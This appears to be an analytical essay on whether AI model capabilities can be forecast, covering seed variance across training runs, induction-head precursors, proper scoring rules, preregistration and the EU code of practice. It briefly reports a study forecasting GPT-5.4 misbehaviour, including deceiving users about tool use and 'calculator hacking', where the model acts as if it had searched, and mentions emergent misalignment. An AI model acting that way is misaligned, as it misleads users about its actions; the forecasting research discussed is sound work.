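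*PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced the repeated Pythia runs, reached the more reassuring conclusion that language modelling "remains largely stable" across seeds, with some exceptions. The two findings are compatible, because average performance can be stable while a particular ability varies between runs. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the overall training loss of their 80 copies of Qwen formed a single smooth peak, although their MMLU results split. Models of the same size, trained on the same text to a similar loss, can therefore still differ in what they can do.

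There is less evidence for larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight training runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models. Some benchmark scores varied greatly, even when all the models read the data in the same order, but HellaSwag scores and the average prediction error were fairly stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average benchmark score varied by only half a point across three seeds. But on a grammar test, the measured effect of a new training method ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have made the method look either harmful or helpful. Most of the comparisons in that paper still use one run each because of the cost.

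Chance also affects training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) describes eight runs of one method, six of which learned to solve several kinds of equation. Runs that stalled had mostly learned to solve the easiest kind.

### Whether the result of a run is unpredictable in principle

Before a run starts, a forecaster may be able to predict how likely the model is to gain an ability, but not whether it will. As with the biased coin, the best forecast is a probability equal to the share of runs that succeed, unless something about the particular run indicates its result.

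A computer's random numbers are determined by a seed, so on hardware that does its arithmetic in exactly the same order every time, repeating a run with the same seed, data and program gives the same model. Someone who knows all three therefore has enough information to determine the result, but working it out is difficult. The obvious method is to carry out the run, which takes too much computation to count as a forecast. If the process is computationally irreducible, no exact method takes less. Training a smaller model with the same seed doesn't help either, because its starting weights are unrelated to the larger model's.

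Even with a fixed seed, repeated runs may differ. Graphics chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and small differences can grow during training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the final loss varied among models with 300 million parameters. Changing only the starting weights produced 93% as much spread as changing both the weights and the data order, and changing only the data order produced 88%. Each figure comes from just five runs, but both fit earlier findings, cited in the paper, that a small instability is enough to cause most of the variation.

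These results make a better case for unpredictability in principle than any surprise in the historical record, because only chance differs between the runs. But they don't prove that no method could predict a run's outcome. If success depends on which attention heads start out close to a useful pattern, someone might learn to recognise promising starting weights before training, which Zhao and colleagues didn't try to do.

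The claim also applies only to some cases. Where 99% of runs succeed, a forecast of success will nearly always be right. In these experiments, larger models usually learned a given task more reliably, so luck matters most for abilities that a model can only just learn. A company's largest model probably has some such abilities, but nobody has trained a model of that size enough times to measure how often it learns them.

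Knowing that chance affects whether a model learns an ability can improve forecasts. If 10% of runs at a small size learn the ability, a researcher who trains one model will probably miss it, but one who trains 29 has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹). Training small models repeatedly could therefore reveal an ability where a single run would suggest that models of that size can't learn it.

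### Forecasts made during training

Once a run is under way, a forecaster can look inside the model. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) says that nobody can predict exactly when a capability will appear in a given run. A single-author preprint from the same year reports predicting this for one ability, with a margin of error.

The ability is copying from earlier in a text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears once and "Ada" appears again later, the model predicts "Lovelace". It does this with an *induction head*, an attention head that finds a word that previously followed "Ada". The induction head works only if a *previous-token head*, earlier in the network, has marked each word with the word before it. Since the previous-token head has to form first during training, it can serve as a warning that the copying ability is coming.

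The researcher trained 30 small networks that differed only in their seeds. The order in which their previous-token heads formed almost exactly matched the order in which they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median warning came 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well, so the high correlation is not very impressive alone. Networks that learn quickly may reach every stage early. The heads are a useful precursor because of their lead time, whereas the loss rule gave only 50 steps' notice.

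The researcher then applied the rule, unchanged, to two training set-ups it hadn't been fitted to. The predicted intervals contained the time the ability appeared in all 10 runs of one set-up and 9 of 10 runs of the other. But the rule assumed a fixed number of steps between the warning and the ability, and in other experiments, changing either the learning rate (how strongly each step adjusts the parameters) or the number of examples per step could alter that number by a factor of about 2.3.

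Across 80 runs, however, the warning typically came at about 84% of the step at which the ability appeared. The researcher therefore replaced the fixed number of steps with a multiplier, predicting that the ability would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the warning. A warning at step 5,000, for example, would put the ability between steps 5,550 and 6,800. In a third blind test, with a new learning rate, the ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 5 runs. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because an interval that is right only 70% of the time would still succeed in all 5 runs about 17% of the time.

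The original warning rule failed badly in an artificial language designed to trigger false alarms. Knowing the previous word was useful in its own right in this language, so training favoured previous-token heads even in networks that never learned to copy. When the researcher prevented ten networks from learning to copy, the rule gave a false alarm on all ten. A revised rule, which also required early signs of copying in the network's behaviour, gave no false alarms in 33 runs where the ability couldn't develop. In separate experiments on grokking, no method was accurate enough to keep false alarms down to 5%.

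The successful forecasts concern one simple ability in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. The precursor also came first in public language models, but these had at most about a billion parameters. Most abilities that worry people have no known precursor. A company that trains its largest model once also has no set of similar runs from which to estimate the interval. If the 84% figure held for a large model trained at a constant speed, the precursor of an ability that appeared on day 90 would appear on about day 76. Two weeks would be enough to prepare a test or pause the run, but most of the computing would already be done.

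The researcher recorded the plans and rules in Git, a system for tracking changes to files, before collecting the data they were meant to predict. As *Implementing Adaptive Preregistration with Git and Github* explains, Git can give each version a time stamp and a unique identifier. The identifier depends on the contents, so a reader can use it to check that the wording hasn't changed. The time stamp is less reliable, because the person saving a version can set it to any date. The preprint acknowledges that no third party registered the forecasts. Records kept by the website that hosts the files, or a copy that somebody else made at the time, would be better evidence that the plans and rules came before the data.

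No one seems to have published an independent replication yet. The networks are small enough that the researcher ran the whole study on one consumer graphics card, so another group could repeat it cheaply.

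## What evidence would establish unpredictability

Failed forecasts can never prove that an ability was unpredictable in principle, because another method might succeed, and a single method that works would refute the claim. Eclipses, for example, were predictable even before Babylonian astronomers noticed that they recur in a cycle of about 18 years, no matter how many people might have guessed the dates wrong.

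Failed attempts to predict an ability are still evidence that it is unpredictable, and they are stronger evidence when the methods differ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some practical method could predict the ability, and that if one exists, each serious attempt has a 50% chance of finding it. After three independent failures, the probability that such a method exists falls to about 11%. If all three attempts used the same idea and would all succeed or fail together, it falls only to 33%.

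Evidence can therefore gradually strengthen the claim that an ability was unpredictable, but a proof can show only that a specified class of methods could not have predicted it from specified information. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), describes how models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Failed forecasts can support that description, but not the stronger claim that nobody could have predicted a particular ability.

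### A graded standard

We can grade the evidence by which of the following conditions it meets. Each one rules out a more ordinary reason why nobody foresaw the outcome.

1. Somebody posed the question beforehand. Otherwise the outcome may simply have been unasked.
2. Several forecasters with independent methods registered full probability distributions. This excludes faulty memories and a single careless forecaster. A distribution also separates people who admitted they had little idea from people who were confidently wrong.
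3. Under a proper scoring rule, the forecasts did no better than simple baselines, such as assuming that nothing would change. This excludes forecasts that were inaccurate but still informative.
4. A method frozen on earlier data, with every detail fixed in advance, also failed. This excludes the possibility that people judged badly while that method would have worked.
5. Repeated training runs gave the noise floor, meaning the error that remains because of chance, and the best forecasts were already close to it. This excludes a large error that a better method could still remove.
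6. A proof shows that no method in a stated class can succeed with the stated information. This excludes even the untried methods in that class.

Forecasts, scores and frozen methods can show that nobody has predicted an outcome. Only the noise floor and a proof give direct evidence about untried methods. The scaling curves that look identical until they break come close to proving that the break is unpredictable to a forecaster who sees only past error rates, measured with ordinary precision. That argument would not apply to a forecaster who can also look inside the model.

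Freezing the method matters because a backtest can be very misleading. In the grokking experiments in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, one monitoring rule seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms when the researcher fixed it and tried it on fresh runs. It had mostly been detecting his own interventions in the training rather than the approach of the new ability. Freezing the method also stops sceptics from waiting for the outcome and then picking a formula that fails to predict it.

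### Scoring forecasts against a baseline

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance and states the probability p. Their expected Brier score is

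0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is lowest when p is 0.7. If the penalty were the plain difference between p and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. The forecaster would then do best by claiming to be certain, and we couldn't tell whether a confident mistake reflected a real belief. For a numerical result such as a benchmark score, we can ask for the probability that it will exceed 10%, 20% and so on, and average the Brier scores.

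These scores mean little without a baseline. If one in ten abilities of a certain kind appears in each new model, a forecaster who always says 10% will average 0.09. That looks excellent beside the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but it requires no knowledge of any particular ability.

Failing to beat a baseline can also be bad luck. Suppose a forecaster answers 20 independent yes-or-no questions, each with a base rate of 50%. They pick the right side 60% of the time and always give the side they pick a probability of 60%. This forecaster has skill, but has about a 40% chance of failing to beat someone who always says 50%. With 500 questions, that chance falls to about 1%. A few failures on small sets of questions are therefore weak evidence that nobody has any skill.

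A team at OpenAI went through most of this procedure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools. They took real conversations between users and an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. They scored each predicted rate p with another proper rule,

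−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

where N is the number of replies they sampled after release and K is the number that showed the misbehaviour.

On 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their forecasts beat a baseline that assumes the previous model's rates will continue, but they did slightly worse on average. This doesn't show that the changes were unpredictable, because common kinds of misbehaviour affect this average much more than rare ones. Over three releases, two of them backtests, the method also correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes of at least 1.5-fold, while the baseline predicts no changes.

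The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. They made this estimate after seeing the results, so it isn't a successful forecast, but it shows how a 21-fold error can come from a fixable fault in the method.

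### Outcomes that nobody asked about

An outcome that nobody asked about cannot meet even the first condition, because there is no forecast to score. But people can forecast whether any outcome they did not list will occur. For example, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

They tested this on roughly 700,000 replies. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds of behaviour, which kept the total chance of missing one below 5%. The audit found no new kinds of behaviour. The assumption about the audit is the weakest part of the argument, because the evidence for it comes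 from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking. That behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the team later simulated that model's release.

Statisticians can also estimate the chance that the next conversation will show a kind of behaviour testers haven't seen. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If testers read 10,000 conversations and 20 kinds of odd behaviour each appear exactly once, the chance is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The estimate applies only to the same model with the same sort of users.

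Researchers could go further and ask forecasters for lists, all of the same length, of phenomena they expect somebody to discover in the next year. Each item would need a probability and an experiment that could confirm it. A forecaster could list "a model trained to give bad medical advice will become hostile when asked about politics", but not "models will generalise in strange ways", which is too vague to test.

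Judges would then have to decide which items had come true, and they would be tempted to stretch the wording. To counter this, organisers could show them real discoveries mixed with invented ones, without saying which are which. If an item matches half of the invented discoveries, it deserves little credit for matching a real one. Organisers could also run the experiments for a random sample of items, since otherwise a correct prediction that nobody tested would count as a miss.

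Lists of the phenomena that forecasters expect would measure imagination as well as foresight. If a thousand forecasters all left out a phenomenon that researchers later discovered, that would be good evidence that it was hard to think of, but the forecasters might still have predicted it correctly if asked about it.

### Language models with an early cut-off

A language model trained only on text from before 2020 could forecast GPT-3's abilities without hindsight, which no researcher today can do. Developers could build it with the latest training methods, since a method invented later still counts. If the model forecast many past surprises well, its success would refute the claim that they were unpredictable. Poor forecasts would show only that one more method had failed, perhaps because there was too little old text to train a good forecaster.

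The main difficulty is *leakage*, where information from after the cut-off reaches the forecaster. Developers may have fine-tuned the model on later text, or somebody may have updated an old web page without changing its date. The question itself can also hint at the answer. Asking whether GPT-3 will learn to add three-digit numbers suggests that it did, so the test needs equally plausible questions to which the answer is no.

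A small leak is enough to make a model look skilled. Suppose a model has seen the answers to 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest. It will get about 20 + 40 = 60 right, as many as a forecaster with modest but real skill. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this, because nobody can check whether it did.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) describes one way to check for leakage. The paper tested whether language models without internet access could forecast the results of economics experiments from the researchers' registered plans. Because the models might still have known some results despite their cut-off dates, the paper repeated the analysis without the studies they had predicted best. The findings stayed much the same even when a fairly large share of the studies was removed. This check is demanding because it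 also removes genuine successes, but it might miss a model that had picked up slight hints about many studies. Another check would be to include old lottery draws, since a model that beats chance on those must have seen the results.

Leakage makes past outcomes look more predictable than they were. It can therefore make a claim of unpredictability seem refuted when it isn't, but it can't explain why a model failed to predict an outcome.

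Forecasts about the future avoid the problem. ForecastBench compares AI systems with human superforecasters on questions that nobody can answer yet, and several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The questions come from prediction platforms and from series of economic and other data, so systems that do well on them may not do as well at forecasting the abilities of new models. Even so, anyone who registers human forecasts about a new model could easily add several from AI systems.

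### What developers register and what the EU asks for

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped other developers would do the same. But it had made its own forecast of GPT-4's loss shortly after training started.

The GPT-5.4 study, a later registration by OpenAI staff, doesn't fulfil that plan, because Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour instead of ability and needed the finished model to do it. They did register their forecasts publicly, on the Open Science Framework, so outsiders can check the wording and the dates. They registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and new ones from an improved simulation on 20 April, after the release. They say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

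They later found that they had entered one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was. The p-value for their main comparison, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as good, was 0.64 with the first forecasts, 0.20 with the new ones, and 0.66 after the correction. Their method would have looked more promising if they had reported only the April version.

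Researchers outside the companies can also register forecasts and methods. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 existing models and then, on 25 March 2026, fixed its whole procedure and its rules for choosing future models. It later applied the procedure to six models released after that date, so nobody could have tuned the procedure to them. It treated the first as the real test and the other five as follow-ups. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) contains 11 forecasts about models expected between May and October 2026 and a promise to report every result. Its researchers kept the record themselves, without an independent registry.

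The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for forecasts. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must define levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions.

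These estimates could become a useful forecasting record. Companies must send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the document containing them within five business days of adopting it, and each update must include a date, a version number and a list of changes. The Office could compare old estimates with what happened, but the measures that call for the estimates don't require anyone to do so. Companies also define their own levels, so their forecasts may not be comparable. A range such as "one to five years" would also be hard to prove wrong.

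The code also covers outcomes nobody asked about, since it requires companies to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission has discussed the forecasts with the companies that signed the code and is considering combining the forecasts across the industry.

### The case against registration

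The amount of work registration takes varies greatly. Recording a probability takes minutes, and small prizes attracted dozens of forecasters to the Hypermind contest. The studies of OpenAI's models were much larger, covering about 1.3 million conversations. Measuring the noise floor for a company's largest model would be the most expensive step, because it would require training the model several times.

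A stronger objection to publishing forecasts is that they could reveal secrets. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety. A forecast that "a model trained with ten times the computing power will score 60%" would reveal a company's plans, and a forecast that a dangerous ability is close could help people who want to misuse it.

A company can deal with part of this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the forecast and revealing the text later. The company could still cheat by publishing hashes of forecasts of 40%, 50% and 60% and later revealing only the most accurate one, so a registry would have to count the hashes and require the company to reveal every forecast. Companies could also send their forecasts to the AI Office, which has to keep what they submit confidential.

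Forecasts can also change what developers do. Suppose a company predicts that its next model will be good at designing computer viruses, and therefore removes texts about viruses from the training data. The model turns out to be bad at it, and the forecast looks wrong because the company acted on it. To avoid this, the company could forecast what will happen if it trains the model without filtering the data, then test a smaller model trained on the unfiltered data. Developers can also make a forecast come true. A team that has promised a score of 60% may keep adjusting the model until it reaches 60%, so the result is weak evidence that the team could predict the score.

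A company may also prefer not to foresee a danger. Under the EU code, a company that can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable must act before proceeding, for example by restricting the model's release. An honest early forecast can therefore cost the company money, and a written one could help someone who sues it. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares more about the score than about these consequences. This is a good reason to collect forecasts from independent people as well, even though they know less about the company's plans.

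### Three past surprises measured against the standard

Few-shot learning in GPT-3, the 2022 record on MATH and emergent misalignment all surprised people who work on AI, but none comes close to meeting the whole standard.

| Condition | GPT-3's few-shot learning | MATH score in 2022 | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question posed beforehand | Partly | Yes | No |
| Independent registered distributions | No | Partly | No |
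| No better than baselines under a proper score | No | Not shown | No |
| Failure of a frozen method | No | No | No |
| Noise floor from repeated runs | No | No | Partly |
| Proof | No | No | No |

OpenAI only partly posed the question about few-shot learning, because its 2019 speculation was too vague to score. It might still be possible to run the missing test of a method fixed in advance. If OpenAI has kept the smaller GPT-3 models, it could apply the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues to arithmetic without changing the method.

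The MATH result has the best evidence of the three. The organisers fixed the question in advance, and both the Hypermind crowd and Eli Lifland registered probability distributions. But both relied on human judgement and much the same published trends, so they weren't two fully independent methods. They also may not have done worse than a simple baseline. The crowd's forecast was 37.6 points too low, while assuming that the score would stay at 6.9% gives an error of 43.4 points. One result can't settle that comparison, especially since it depended so much on when Google published Minerva. Nobody had fixed a forecasting method in advance, such as a base rate for how fast scores rise on new benchmarks, and nobody has shown how much Minerva's score would vary between training runs.

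As far as anyone knows, nobody had asked whether emergent misalignment would occur until it was discovered. The team's blind survey partly makes up for this, but without published ratings or probabilities, nobody can score the answers or compare them with a baseline.

Other researchers have since produced the effect in many models, so the surprise was probably not due to chance in one training run. This is evidence against the effect being unpredictable in principle, because researchers can develop a forecasting method from an effect that recurs reliably. They could now test such a method, without changing it further, on kinds of fine-tuning that nobody has tried.
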